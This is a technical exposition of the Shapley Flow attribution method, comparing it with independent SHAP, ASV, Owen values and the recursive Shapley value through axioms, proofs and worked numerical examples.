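Wang and colleagues define a boundary as a division of the graph's nodes into two sets, D and F. D contains all the sources, F contains the output, and no edge runs from F to D. We can think of D as the data and F as the model. The edges from D to F form the cut, and they are the inputs to F.

The two-feature example has two boundaries:

- If D contains only X1 and N2, the model side includes the equation that computes X2. The cut consists of X1 → f, X1 → X2 and N2 → X2, with scores 1.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 6.
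- If D also contains X2, the model side is just f. The cut consists of X1 → f and X2 → f, with scores 1.5 + 4.5 = 6.

Every cut accounts for the entire change in output because every path from a source to the output crosses it exactly once. Credit is also conserved at every node between the sources and the output, which is why the method is called Shapley Flow. Each path that enters such a node also leaves it, so its credit counts once on each side. For example, the edges into X2 have scores of 1.5 and 3, and the edge out of it has a score of 4.5.

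The sprinkler graph has five boundaries. In the additive version, each of the three paths carries one unit:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| season → rain | 1 |
| season → sprinkler | 2 |
| rain → wetness | 1 |
| sprinkler → wetness | 1 |
| sprinkler → output | 1 |
| wetness → output | 2 |

The scores of the edges leaving the season add up to 3, which was its ASV. The edges entering the output give the sprinkler 1 and the wetness 2, as independent SHAP did. One set of edge scores thus contains both explanations, as well as those for the cuts in between. If we leave the wetness out of the graph, the season's edges still score 1 and 2, whereas its causal Shapley value changes.

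The two sides of the dispute between explanations "true to the model" and "true to the data" draw the boundary in different places. Changing the inputs of f separately puts it directly in front of f, while changing a cause and letting its effects follow puts it further back, so that the equations linking the features belong to the model.

On-manifold SHAP fits the scheme only with a specially drawn graph. Wang and colleagues add a filled-in copy of each feature, which the model uses in place of the original, and draw an edge from every feature to every copy. In the earlier example of two identical features, where the model uses only X1, the filled-in copy of X1 takes the correct value as soon as either feature is present, so the two features share the credit equally. This split is faithful to a "model" that includes the filling-in step. But an edge in such a graph can run from an effect to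 the filled-in value of its cause, so the edges no longer represent causal influence.

### Does the last cut always give independent SHAP?

Wang and colleagues present Shapley Flow as a generalisation of SHAP, ASV and the Owen value. It reduces to SHAP on flat graphs, in which no feature affects another and each has a single edge, leading to the model. Every path is then one edge long, and depth-first search can take the features in any of the n! orders, so the path formula becomes the ordinary Shapley formula. Because absent features keep their background values, the scores are those of independent SHAP.

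Although the graph of the two-feature example isn't flat, its last cut gives 1.5 to X1 and 4.5 to X2, the same scores as independent SHAP. This agreement depends on the form of the model. The score of X1 → f is the average effect of switching X1 from 0 to 1 inside the model, and the size of that effect depends on X2. In the four runs, X2 is 0, 1, 2 and 3 when the switch happens. Independent SHAP uses only the background and foreground values of X2, so it averages over 0 and 3. Because the effect of the switch equals X2, both averages are 1.5.

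For the model f = X1·X2², the effect of the switch is X2² instead. Its average is 3.5 over 0, 1, 4 and 9, and 4.5 over 0 and 9. The output rises by 9 in total, so the last cut in Shapley Flow gives (3.5, 5.5), and independent SHAP gives (4.5, 4.5). Wang and colleagues claim equality only for flat graphs, so this doesn't contradict them. Someone who wants independent SHAP scores should compute them on a flat graph, because the last cut of a deeper graph may give different scores.

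The values 1 and 2 enter the calculation because X2 would take them if only one of its causes had changed. Shapley Flow can still give the model impossible inputs, an objection that critics raise against independent SHAP. When N2 comes first and X1's edge to X2 comes before its direct edge, the model predicts from X1 = 0 and X2 = 3. With N2 at 2, the graph could produce X2 = 3 only if X1 were 1. Any method that opens the routes out of a feature separately will sometimes pass one value of the feature to the model and a different value to the rest of the graph.

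### Does the first cut always give ASV?

A source node's score is the sum of the credit on its outgoing edges. According to Wang and colleagues, these scores match those of ASV if the causal graph models all the dependencies among the features. In the two-feature example, X1 gets 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 and N2 gets 3, while ASV gave 2 to X1 and 4 to X2.

The two methods have different players here. Depth-first search finishes one source before starting the next, so the source scores are ordinary Shapley values for a game between X1 and N2. Each source adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, for an average of 3. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* derives this result for any graph in which every feature has its own noise node. At the cut next to the noise nodes, Shapley Flow reduces to the usual Shapley division among independent causes.

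ASV, as Frye and colleagues define it, orders only features. N2 isn't a feature, and it affects the result only when X2 takes its foreground value, so X1 always comes first. To get (3, 3) from ASV, we would have to make N2 a player as well. X2 would then come last and receive no credit, since its two causes already determine it.

Even this isn't always enough. Frye and colleagues' standard weighting makes all feature orders that put causes before effects equally likely, which can favour some sources over others. Suppose that A and B are sources, A causes C, the model computes B·C, and all the values go from 0 to 1. Three orders put A before C: (A, C, B), (A, B, C) and (B, A, C). Whichever source comes second completes the product and gets all the credit. A comes second in only one of the three orders, so ASV gives 1/3 to A and 2/3 to B. Shapley Flow starts with either source equally often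 and gives 1/2 to each. ASV allows other weights, and the difference would disappear if they made both sources equally likely to come first.

The claim therefore holds when the graph has a single source, as in the sprinkler example. With several sources, it holds when the sources are players in ASV and all their orders have equal weight. This matters for Wang and colleagues' comparisons on data, because they found no public implementation of ASV and reported Shapley Flow's scores for the noise nodes as ASV. In the two-feature example, their "ASV" would be (3, 3).

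### Groups of features and the Owen value

The Owen value, which dates from 1977, is a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes it as applying the Shapley value in two stages, first between the groups and then within them. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that it averages only over orderings of the players in which the members of each group are consecutive.

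Depth-first search produces exactly such orders if the graph on the input side is a tree, meaning that every node except the root has one parent. Suppose the root has two children, white blood cell count and a group called "blood pressure", and the group's children are systolic and diastolic pressure. The search can't leave the group until it has updated both pressures. The score of the edge into each measurement is therefore that measurement's Owen value.

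Now suppose the model outputs 1, an alarm, if at least one of the three measurements is abnormal, and 0 otherwise. All three are normal in the background and abnormal in the foreground. The first measurement to change raises the output from 0 to 1, so it gets all the credit. Without groups, each measurement comes first in a third of the orderings and gets 1/3. If the two pressures are grouped, the blood cell count comes first in half the orderings and gets 1/2, and each pressure gets 1/4.

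The size of this shift matters in practice because someone has to choose the groups. Wang and colleagues added nodes to their health data graph for blood pressure, inflammation, blood iron and blood protein, each grouping related measurements. Adding such a node can change the scores of the measurements below it even if the model and the data stay the same. López and Saboya (2009), in *On the relationship between Shapley and Owen values*, prove that averaging the Owen values over all groupings of the same shape gives the Shapley value. In the alarm example, each measurement is left ungrouped in one of the three possible groupings, so its average score is (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/3.

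The Owen value allows only one level of groups. If the tree contains groups within groups, the search keeps each group's members together at every level, and the scores are instead Winter values, which extend the Owen value to nested groups.

### Reading the scores

An edge score is an average change in the output over the runs. It generally differs from the amount by which the output would fall if that edge alone stopped working, because in that case every other edge would already have passed on its foreground value. The two-feature example shows how large the gap can be:

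| Edge | Shapley Flow score | Fall in output if only this edge is removed |
|---|---|---|
| X1 → f | 1.5 | 3 |
| X1 → X2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| N2 → X2 | 3 | 4 |
| X2 → f | 4.5 | 6 |

Wang and colleagues recommend edge scores partly because they help users think about what would happen if a causal link broke. If the model and all the structural equations are linear, an edge's score is exactly how much the output would fall without that edge. Otherwise the score is only a guide. In this example, X1's two edges have equal scores, but removing the direct edge would lower the output by 3 units and removing the other would lower it by only 2. To check a particular link, a user can remove it from the graph and compute the new prediction.

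Adding up the scores of all the edges can overstate the change in output, because each path's credit is counted once for every edge on the path. The four edge scores in the example sum to 10.5, although the output rises by only 6. The path X1 → f has one edge, so its 1.5 units count once. The other two paths have two edges each, so their 1.5 and 3 units count twice, and 1.5 + 3 + 6 = 10.5. The excess is larger for longer paths. One of Wang and colleagues' test cases is a chain of four variables, each an exact copy of the one before, with a model that uses only the last. Each of the four edges gets credit for the full change in output, so their scores sum to four times that change.

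The scores also sum to more than the total change of 6 if we turn edge scores into feature scores by adding up each feature's outgoing edges, as Wang and colleagues suggest. X1 gets 3 and X2 gets 4.5, which makes 7.5, because both scores include the 1.5 units that travel from X1 through X2. Of the 6 units, 4.5 pass through X2 and 3 start at X1, but these amounts overlap, so they can't serve as shares of one total. Sun and colleagues object to Shapley Flow on this ground, since Shapley's efficiency axiom requires the scores of all players to sum to the total change. Shapley Flow meets that condition on each cut separately, so a user who wants shares has to choose a cut first, which amounts to deciding what counts as the model.

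Adding up the scores of a feature's outgoing edges can also hide the influence that Shapley Flow was meant to reveal. If the direct edge from age to a prediction scored +2 and the edge from age to blood pressure scored −2, age would get a total of zero, as if it had no influence.

Sun and colleagues also object that only sources can bring new influence into the graph, while a node like X2 just passes on what it has received. This fairly describes a graph without noise nodes. If X1 fully determined X2, the whole change of 6 would start at X1. With N2 added, the 4.5 units that leave X2 consist of 1.5 inherited from X1 and 3 from N2. Those 3 units measure what X2 contributes beyond the influence of its cause.

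## Which axioms single out Shapley Flow, and what does the proof assume?

Wang and colleagues justify Shapley Flow's depth-first runs with axioms. They adapt three of Shapley's conditions to edges, add a new one that connects the different cuts, and prove that only Shapley Flow satisfies all four. Their result also depends on which orders of edge updates they allow and the weight they give each order. A different list of axioms can lead to a different method. For example, Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021) prove in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* that only the recursive Shapley value satisfies their axioms.

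### Four axioms for edges

In Shapley Flow, partial histories take the place of coalitions, with ν as their worth. Let H be the set of allowed histories, which the next part defines, and let [ ] be the empty history. The axioms are:

- Efficiency: on every cut, the edge scores add up to (1/|H|) · Σ_h ν(h) − ν([ ]), the average final worth minus the starting worth.
- Linearity: this is the same as in Shapley's theorem, but applied to edge scores.
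- Dummy edge: if adding an edge never changes the worth of any allowed partial history, the edge gets zero.
- Boundary consistency: an edge that belongs to two cuts gets the same score on both.

For an actual model, every complete history ends at the prediction f(x). Efficiency then means that the scores on each cut add up to f(x) − f(x′). The average is needed because the proof also covers games whose final worth depends on the order of the updates.

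Boundary consistency is easy to violate, for example by applying the ordinary Shapley formula to each cut separately. In the variant of the two-feature example with f = X1·X2², this gives X1 → f a score of 4.5 on the last cut, where the method is the same as independent SHAP. On the cut next to X1 and N2, the edge shares credit with X1 → X2 and N2 → X2, and its score is about 3.83. The edge and the model are the same in both calculations, but the second also accounts for how X2 is produced. Shapley Flow gives the edge 3.5 on both cuts.

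Efficiency and boundary consistency together imply flow conservation. In the original two-feature example, the edge scores on each cut add up to 6, and X1 → f has the same score on both cuts. The scores of the two edges into X2 must therefore add up to the score of the edge out of it. The same argument works for any node between the sources and the output.

Boundary consistency also means that expanding the model f into a graph of its internal steps doesn't change the scores of edges further upstream. Wang and colleagues call this implementation invariance.

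Heskes and colleagues objected that ASV's scores can jump when someone adds an edge of zero strength. The dummy axiom addresses this objection. In Shapley Flow, such an edge gets a score of zero, and the other edges keep their scores because following it changes nothing.

### Which histories are allowed?

Each cut has its own histories. As *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* explains, an update that crosses the cut reaches the output immediately, because everything beyond the cut counts as one model. If we move the cut closer to the output, some of the steps hidden inside that model become visible, and one history on the old cut can correspond to several on the new one. Wang and colleagues call this expanding the history.

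They compare histories at the finest boundary, where all of the model's inputs are on the data side. Let HE(h) be the set of histories that h can expand into there. A history h is boundary-consistent if we can choose one history h_B for every boundary B so that

(⋂_B HE(h_B)) ∩ HE(h) ≠ ∅

For a history h to be boundary-consistent, at least one fully detailed history must expand both h and some history on every other cut. Only boundary-consistent histories belong to H.

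Wang and colleagues' counterexample shows what can go wrong if we allow all histories. It has four edges. Edge d leads to a node A, and edges b and c lead out of A towards the output. Edge a reaches the output without passing through A. There are two cuts:

- The coarse cut contains a and d, so A belongs to the model.
- The fine cut contains a, b and c, so A belongs to the data.

Edges b and c can pass on a change only after it has arrived through d. Eight orders meet this condition, although the paper's appendix lists only seven, omitting the order d, a, b, c. On the coarse cut, a change that arrives through d continues immediately through b and c, so a can't come between any of these three edges. This rules out four of the eight orders.

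Wang and colleagues then construct a game on the fine cut. Its worth is 1 after exactly d, b, a or exactly d, c, a, and 0 after every other partial history. Edge a raises the worth to 1 when it comes between b and c, and the last edge brings it back to 0. If all eight orders count equally, a gets 2/8 = 1/4, while b and c get −1/8 each. On the coarse cut, the worth is always 0, so a is a dummy and gets 0 instead of 1/4.

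No model could produce this game, because the worth is 1 after d, b, a but 0 after d, a, b, and both orders leave the model with the same inputs. But the same problem arises with actual models. In the two-feature example, let s be an added source that points to X1 and N2. Then s → N2 corresponds to a, s → X1 to d, X1 → f to b, and X1 → X2 to c. The table gives the credit for edge a in both games.

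| Order | Possible on the coarse cut? | Credit to a, constructed game | Credit to a, two-feature example |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, d, b, c | yes | 0 | 2 |
| a, d, c, b | yes | 0 | 2 |
| d, a, b, c | no | 0 | 2 |
| d, a, c, b | no | 0 | 2 |
| d, b, a, c | no | 1 | 4 |
| d, c, a, b | no | 1 | 2 |
| d, b, c, a | yes | 0 | 4 |
| d, c, b, a | yes | 0 | 4 |
| Average of all eight | | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Average of the four possible | | 0 | 3 |

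N2's edge scores 3 on the coarse cut. It gets the same score on the fine cut only if we exclude the four orders that the coarse cut can't represent, which leaves the four depth-first orders.

### Why at most one set of scores fits

The uniqueness proof adapts a standard proof of Shapley's theorem. The standard proof writes every game with v(∅) = 0 as a weighted sum of unanimity games, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all the members of some set T and 0 otherwise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that there are 2^d − 1 unanimity games for d players and that they form a basis, so the weights are unique. By linearity, the scores for the unanimity games determine the scores for every other game.

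Wang and colleagues use ordered lists of edge updates instead of sets. For a list O, the carrier game v^O gives a partial history a worth of 1 if it begins with O, and 0 otherwise. The proof fixes one cut and considers the lists that end with an edge on that cut:

1. In the carrier game of O, the worth changes only when the last edge of O completes the list. All other edges on the cut are dummies and get zero.
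2. By efficiency, the last edge gets the average final worth, which is the fraction of allowed histories that begin with O.
3. The carrier games are linearly independent. Suppose that a weighted sum of them is zero for every partial history, but some weights are not zero. Take the shortest list S with a nonzero weight. Only the carrier games of S and of shorter lists can be 1 at S, and the shorter lists all have zero weight. The sum at S is therefore the weight of S, which isn't zero, and this is a contradiction.
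4. Every game on the cut is therefore a weighted sum of carrier games in exactly one way, and linearity determines its scores.

We can also work out the weights. The weight of O is the change in ν when its last edge is added. An edge's score is therefore its average marginal contribution over the allowed histories, as in the Shapley Flow formula. Consider X1 → f in the two-feature example, on the cut next to X1 and N2. Four lists end with this edge, and each begins one of the four allowed histories:

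| List | Change in output from X1 → f | Fraction of histories | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → f | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| X1 → X2, X1 → f | 1 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| N2 → X2, X1 → f | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| N2 → X2, X1 → X2, X1 → f | 3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |

The products add up to 1.5, the edge's Shapley Flow score.

The proof uses only efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom. It doesn't need boundary consistency as a separate axiom, because the other axioms already refer to the set H of boundary-consistent histories. Once we accept H, the axioms fix the scores on each cut, and the existence proof shows that the scores agree across cuts.

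### Why Shapley Flow fits

To show that Shapley Flow satisfies the axioms, Wang and colleagues start with the boundary that has only the source s on the data side and move one node at a time from the model side to the data side. They can reach every boundary this way, because the moves can be reversed from any boundary. Its data side must contain a node whose outgoing edges all lead to the model side, since otherwise we could follow edges within the data side forever, which is impossible in a graph without cycles. Moving such nodes back to the model side one at a time eventually leaves only s on the data side.

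Now suppose a node c moves from the model side to the data side. Whenever depth-first search updates c, it follows all of c's outgoing edges before it does anything else on the data side. Together, these steps change the output by the same amount as updating c did when it was on the model side, so the edges upstream of c keep their scores. In the two-feature example, X1's two outgoing edges together add 2, 2, 4 and 4 in the four runs. If X1 is part of the model, its incoming edge gets 2 or 4, depending on whether X1 or N2 comes first. Both calculations give an average of 3.

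The axioms refer to boundary-consistent histories, but the algorithm uses depth-first runs, so the proof also has to show that the two are the same. One direction, that every depth-first run is boundary-consistent, is fairly direct. A depth-first run finishes the effects of each update before it starts the next, so the run can be represented at every coarser cut by hiding some of its steps.

For the other direction, suppose that some boundary-consistent history isn't a depth-first order. Moving a node c back to the model side gives a coarser cut, on which the history must have a counterpart. That counterpart can't be a depth-first order either. If it were, the original history would be one too, because c's outgoing edges may follow in any order as long as nothing interrupts them. We can repeat this step until only s is on the data side. The histories on that cut are all the orders of s's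 outgoing edges, and depth-first search can produce every one of them, which contradicts the assumption.

The other axioms are easy to check. Every change in output crosses the cut, so the credits in each run add up to the total change. A dummy edge never changes the output, so it gets zero in every run. The scores are averages of differences, so they are linear in ν.

The equal weights also agree between cuts, because each history on a coarse cut expands into the same number of depth-first orders on a finer one. In the two-feature example, the two orders of X1 and N2 each expand into two depth-first orders. Not every restriction on orders has this property, which is why ASV's standard weighting can favour one source over another.

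### Where is the symmetry axiom?

Shapley's theorem needs symmetry to deal with unanimity games, where the worth is 1 if all the members of a set T are present and 0 otherwise. Efficiency and the dummy axiom imply that the members of T share 1 unit, but they don't determine how. Symmetry makes the shares equal. Without it, other divisions are possible. *Players Indifferent to Cooperate and Characterizations of the Shapley Value* (Manuel, Gonzalez-Aranguena and van den Brink, 2012) describes weighted Shapley values, which divide the unit in proportion to weights assigned to the players. With weights of 3 and 1, two players would get 3/4 and 1/4.

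This question does not arise in the carrier games because only the last edge of the list gets credit. Wang and colleagues say that their use of ordered histories already contains the symmetry assumption. More precisely, the assumption is in the efficiency axiom, which gives every allowed history the same weight.

For example, a model might compute the logical AND of two independent inputs that both change from 0 to 1. The output becomes 1 when whichever input changes last does so, so the game is the sum of two carrier games, one for each order. In the carrier game for "input 1, then input 2", input 2's edge gets all the credit, which is 1/2 because half of the histories have this order. The other carrier game gives 1/2 to input 1's edge. If the efficiency axiom instead gave the first order a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1, the same proof would work, but it would give 0.9 to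 input 2's edge and 0.1 to input 1's.

Someone who looked only at models might not notice the difference, because every history of a model ends at f(x), so the average final output is f(x) whatever the weights. The weights matter only for games whose final worth depends on the order, like the carrier games. No model can produce a carrier game unless all allowed histories begin with the same list, as in a simple chain.

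### Do the axioms fix the scores for actual models?

Suppose we require the axioms only for games that come from models. Efficiency then means that each cut adds up to f(x) − f(x′), and the equal weights disappear from the axioms. Wang and colleagues don't prove uniqueness for this smaller class of games, and the two-feature example shows that it fails. We can run depth-first search as before, but always start with X1, or always with N2:

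| Rule | X1 → f | X1 → X2 | N2 → X2 | X2 → f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X1 first | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Either first, equally often (Shapley Flow) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Always N2 first | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

All three rules satisfy the four axioms on models. The credits on each cut add up to 6, every run gives an edge the same credit on all cuts that contain it, dummy edges get zero credit, and the scores are linear. When X1 always comes first, its two edges get a total of 2 units and N2's edge gets 4, which match the ASV scores of X1 and X2 respectively.

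This is a familiar result for ordinary games. *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (1999) studies rules in which a player's score depends only on that player's marginal contributions. If such a rule is also efficient and monotonic and gives idle players nothing, it must be a random-order value, which averages marginal contributions over orders of the players using any set of probabilities. The Shapley value is the case in which all orders are equally likely. On a flat graph, a model's game is an ordinary game, so the probabilities can be chosen freely there too.

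Axioms can still single out one value on a smaller class of games. Manuel and colleagues mention that Pradeep Dubey characterised the Shapley value on simple games in 1975, and that Abraham Neyman did so in 1989 for the games generated by a single game. Shapley Flow's axioms, however, don't fix the weights once we consider only models.

Fixing this with a symmetry axiom for edges with the same effects can conflict with boundary consistency. Suppose that X2 = X1·N2 and f = X1·X2, with X1 and N2 both going from 0 to 1. The output becomes 1 only when X1 → f, X1 → X2 and the edge into N2 have all delivered their new values. On a cut that contains these three edges, symmetry would give each of them 1/3. On the coarser cut with one edge into X1 and one into N2, it would give each edge 1/2, so the edge into N2 would have two different scores. Shapley Flow gives that edge 1/2 on both cuts and gives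 1/4 to each of X1's outgoing edges.

A workable symmetry axiom would probably have to compare only edges that leave the same node. It is unclear whether such an axiom would guarantee uniqueness for the models on every graph. For now, equal weighting is best seen as a reasonable default for users who have no reason to put one source before another. A user who knows the order in which the sources change, for example, could fix that order and keep the rest of the method.

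### The added source

The proof also assumes that the graph has a single source. Wang and colleagues argue that this loses no generality, because every node in a causal graph has its own noise node, and we can treat all the noise nodes as one. But including this common source can change the scores.

In the two-feature example, the added source s creates a cut on which a single edge carries the whole change in X1, so the two paths through X1 must be consecutive in any boundary-consistent order. Four of the six possible orders of the three paths meet this condition. Without s, X1 and N2 would be on the data side of every boundary, no cut would have a single edge in place of X1's two outgoing edges, and all six orders would be boundary-consistent.

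For f = X1·X2 + X2, the scores happen to be the same with four or six orders. For f = X1·X2², they differ:

| Path | With s (four orders) | Without s (six orders) |
|---|---|---|
| X1 → f | 3.5 | 3.83 |
| X1 → X2 → f | 1.5 | 1.83 |
| N2 → X2 → f | 4 | 3.33 |

The algorithm always adds s, so its results don't depend on whether someone drew a noise node for X1. But the axioms imply those results only if we apply them to the graph that includes s.

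### Other values for order-dependent games

Game theorists had already studied games in which the order of the players matters. In *Implementation and Computation of a Value for Generalized Characteristic Function Games*, Michalak, Szczepański and colleagues (2014) describe universities that invite a foreign expert and have to share the costs. The total cost depends on the expert's route, not only on which universities take part.

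Nowak and Radzik (1994), in *The Shapley Value for n-Person Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form*, extended the Shapley value to such games. Their value lets the players join one after another, credits each with the change in worth on joining, and averages over all n! orders. According to Michalak and colleagues, it is the only value that satisfies three axioms:

- The scores add up to the average worth of the full group over all orders.
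- A player who never changes the worth by joining last gets zero.
- The scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores.

These axioms are close to Wang and colleagues', and they also include no separate symmetry axiom. On a flat graph, where depth-first search can produce every order, Shapley Flow is the Nowak–Radzik value with edges as players. It mainly extends that value by letting edges act more than once and requiring attributions to agree across cuts.

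Sanchez and Bergantiños (1997), in *On values for generalized characteristic functions*, proposed an alternative that averages over all the positions a new player could take in the existing order, instead of assuming that the player joins last. This is the same as averaging the worth of each group over its possible orders and then computing the ordinary Shapley value.

The two values can rank players differently. In a game that Michalak and colleagues use, player 1 alone is worth 1 and player 2 alone is worth 2. Together they are worth 3 if player 1 comes first and 8 if player 2 does. Player 1 contributes 1 when first and 8 − 2 = 6 when second, so the Nowak–Radzik value gives player 1 the average, 3.5. Player 2 contributes 2 in either position and gets 2. The Sánchez–Bergantiños value uses the pair's average worth, (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5, and gives 2.25 to player 1 and 3.25 to player 2.

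The high worth of 8 requires player 2 to come first and player 1 second. The Nowak–Radzik value gives player 1 the benefit for arriving last, while the Sánchez–Bergantiños value shares it. Feng, Driessen and Still, in *Consistency to the Values for Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form*, prefer the Sánchez–Bergantiños value because it considers every position where a player could join. They also say that Nowak and Radzik built symmetry into their definition of a null player, a player who gets zero. In the axioms as Michalak and colleagues state them, that definition gives the last player all the credit, but the equal weighting of orders comes from the efficiency axiom, as in Shapley Flow.

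For a model on a flat graph, the choice makes no difference, because the output depends only on which edges have been updated, so both values reduce to the Shapley value. In a deeper graph, the Sánchez–Bergantiños approach would be hard to combine with boundary consistency, because it would insert an edge at every position in a history. Some of those positions interrupt a depth-first run, which would bring back orders that the coarser cuts can't represent.

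*The extended Shapley value for generalized cooperative games under precedence constraints* (Zou, Zhang, Borkotokey and colleagues, 2020) covers games that are closer to a causal graph. In these games, a coalition's worth depends on the order in which its players join, and some players can join only after others. The paper characterises its value by efficiency, linearity and a null-player axiom. But a rule about which edges must come first isn't enough for Shapley Flow. In Wang and colleagues' counterexample, all eight orders put d before b and c, and four of them still have to be excluded.

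Order-dependent values are more natural for models whose input is a sequence, because different orders are then different inputs and the model can give them different outputs. *OrdShap* (2025), which measures how much a feature's position matters, builds on one such value, the Sánchez–Bergantiños value. In Shapley Flow, by contrast, the order describes only how we get from the background to the foreground.

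### Credit for links in communication networks

Combining the Shapley value with a graph is also a much older idea than Shapley Flow. In 1977, Roger Myerson studied players who can cooperate only if links in a network connect them. The Myerson value takes a coalition's worth to be the sum of the worths of its connected parts, then applies the Shapley formula to the players. Its best-known axioms are component efficiency, which requires the scores in each connected part of the network to add up to that part's worth, and fairness, which requires that removing a link change the scores of the two players it joined by the same amount. The position value, which Borm, Owen and Tijs studied in 1992, applies the Shapley formula to the links instead, then splits each link's score equally between the two players it joins.

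Suppose three players are connected in a line by links 1–2 and 2–3, and they earn 1 unit if players 1 and 3 can cooperate. Players 1 and 3 need player 2 to connect them, so all three are indispensable and the Myerson value gives each 1/3. The position value scores the links first. Both are indispensable, so each scores 1/2, which is split equally between the two players it connects. Player 2 therefore gets 1/2, and players 1 and 3 get 1/4 each.

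Like Shapley Flow, the position value scores connections, but its links have no direction, and they let players cooperate but don't pass on a value. It divides a single total among all the links, whereas Shapley Flow divides the total separately among the edges of each cut.

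## Why do other flow axioms give a different answer?

Like Shapley Flow, the recursive Shapley value (RSV) gives credit to edges, conserves it at every node, and is provably the only method that satisfies its axioms. The two methods give the same scores in the two-feature example, but they disagree in some other graphs because their axioms refer to different games. RSV grew out of an older question in the study of causes about how much of an effect each path carries.

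### How much does a path carry?

The geneticist Sewall Wright answered this question for linear models in 1918. In his method of path coefficients, he multiplied the strengths of the edges along each path. Singal and Michailidis illustrate the method with the model Y = 5·X1 + X2 + X3, where X2 = 2·X1 and X3 = 3·X1. When X1 goes from 0 to 1, Y goes from 0 to 10. The direct path carries 5 units of this change, the path through X2 carries 2 and the path through X3 carries 3.

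In 2001, Pearl proposed measures that also work for nonlinear models. The natural direct effect is the change in Y when X1 takes its foreground value but the features between X1 and Y keep their background values. The natural indirect effect is the change when those features take their foreground values but Y still uses the background value of X1. In the linear example, both effects are 5.

The direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect if the routes interact. Suppose that X2 = X1 and Y = X1·X2. When X1 goes from 0 to 1, so does Y. The direct effect, with X2 held at 0, is 1·0 = 0, and the indirect effect, with X1 held at 0, is 0·1 = 0, so they sum to 0 although Y changes by 1. Pearl called such relationships "strange". X1's two routes interact in the same way in the two-feature example (X2 = X1 + N2 and f = X1·X2 + X2).

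One repair is to measure the second effect only after switching on the first. In the product example, if we switch on the direct route first, it adds 0 and the indirect route adds 1. In the opposite order, the direct route gets the entire 1. Nothing in the model favours either order, and a graph with three routes has six possible orders.

Pearl's path-specific effects apply the same idea to larger graphs. To measure a path's effect, we let only its edges pass on the change, while all other edges keep passing on background values. Both paths in the product example again get zero. The effects can also add up to more than the total change in Y. If Y is the logical OR of X1 and X2 instead of their product, either path alone raises Y to 1, so the effects sum to 2.

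*Quantifying causal influences* (2013), by Dominik Janzing and colleagues, measures the strength of an edge by cutting it. The receiving node then gets random values drawn from the sender's usual distribution, independently of the sender's actual value. The strength is the relative entropy between the joint distributions before and after the cut. If X is a fair coin toss and Y copies it, the edge has a strength of one bit. This measure describes how much an edge matters across a population. It doesn't divide a particular change in output among edges, so it can't replace an attribution.

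### How the recursive Shapley value works

In RSV, each edge is either active or inactive for the whole calculation. An active edge passes on the current value of its starting node, and an inactive edge passes on the background value. Let y(E) be the model's output when the edges in the set E are active, averaged over any noise that isn't itself a source. Then y depends only on which edges are active, not on any order. Edges in Shapley Flow also pass on values, but a single edge can deliver several values in turn.

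The method starts at the sources and works down:

1. Add a node 0 with an edge to every source. Divide the total change in output among these edges with the Shapley formula, keeping all other edges active.
2. At each node j, work out how much credit j would have received if only some set S of its outgoing edges had been active. Call this amount vⱼ(S).
3. Treat j's outgoing edges as players, with vⱼ as the value function, and give each edge its Shapley value.
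4. Continue with the next nodes until all the credit has reached the output.

In symbols,

vⱼ(S) = Σᵢ πᵢⱼ(S)

where i runs over the parents of j, and πᵢⱼ(S) is the score that the edge from i to j would get if only the edges in S were active at j. Computing it means repeating the calculation for the nodes above j, which makes the method recursive.

In the two-feature example, the sources X1 and N2 get 3 each, as in Shapley Flow. N2 has only one outgoing edge, which therefore gets 3. To split X1's credit between its two edges, we need the credit it would have received with fewer of them active:

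| Active edges out of X1 | Output if only X1 changes | Output if only N2 changes | Output if both change | Credit to X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| X1 → f | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| X1 → X2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Each edge is worth 1 if we add it first and 3 − 1 = 2 if we add it second, so each gets 1.5. X2 receives 1.5 from X1 and 3 from N2, and passes all 4.5 to the output.

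The value function has to measure X1's credit, not the output. Once N2 has changed, X1's two edges together raise the output by 4, but X1 has only 3 units to pass on.

For the product Y = X1·X2 with X2 = X1, RSV gives each route half of the change, because neither edge out of X1 is worth anything alone and the two together are worth 1. This split is the average of the results from the two orders that gave opposite answers before.

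### Four axioms at every node

Singal and Michailidis prove that RSV is the only method that satisfies these axioms:

- Flow conservation: the edges out of node 0 share the total change in output, and at every node below it, the credit that comes in equals the credit that goes out.
- Flow nullity: if an edge out of node j never changes vⱼ, whichever of j's other outgoing edges are active, it gets zero.
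- Flow symmetry: if two edges out of the same node j always add the same amount to vⱼ, they get the same score.
- Flow linearity: if we add two value functions at a node, the scores of its edges add up too.

In a 2021 talk, Singal and colleagues illustrated the axioms with Y = X1 + X3 + 2·X4 + 2·X5, where X3 = 5·X1, X4 = X2 and X5 = X2. The graph also has an edge from X2 to X3, although X3 does not depend on X2. When X1 and X2 go from 0 to 1, Y rises by 10, of which X1 gets 6 and X2 gets 4. The edge from X2 to X3 gets zero by nullity. X2's edges to X4 and X5 have the same effect, so each gets 2 by symmetry.

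The uniqueness proof applies Shapley's theorem once per node. At node 0, the players are the edges to the sources, and the four axioms are the same as Shapley's. This determines the credit of every source. The credit that reaches a node further down is then known, and its outgoing edges form another ordinary game.

Only the correspondence between flow conservation and Shapley's efficiency axiom needs an argument. Efficiency makes the scores sum to vⱼ(all edges) − vⱼ(∅). The first term is the credit that j receives. The second is zero because, if none of j's outgoing edges is active, changing j can't affect the output, so every edge into j is redundant and gets zero credit.

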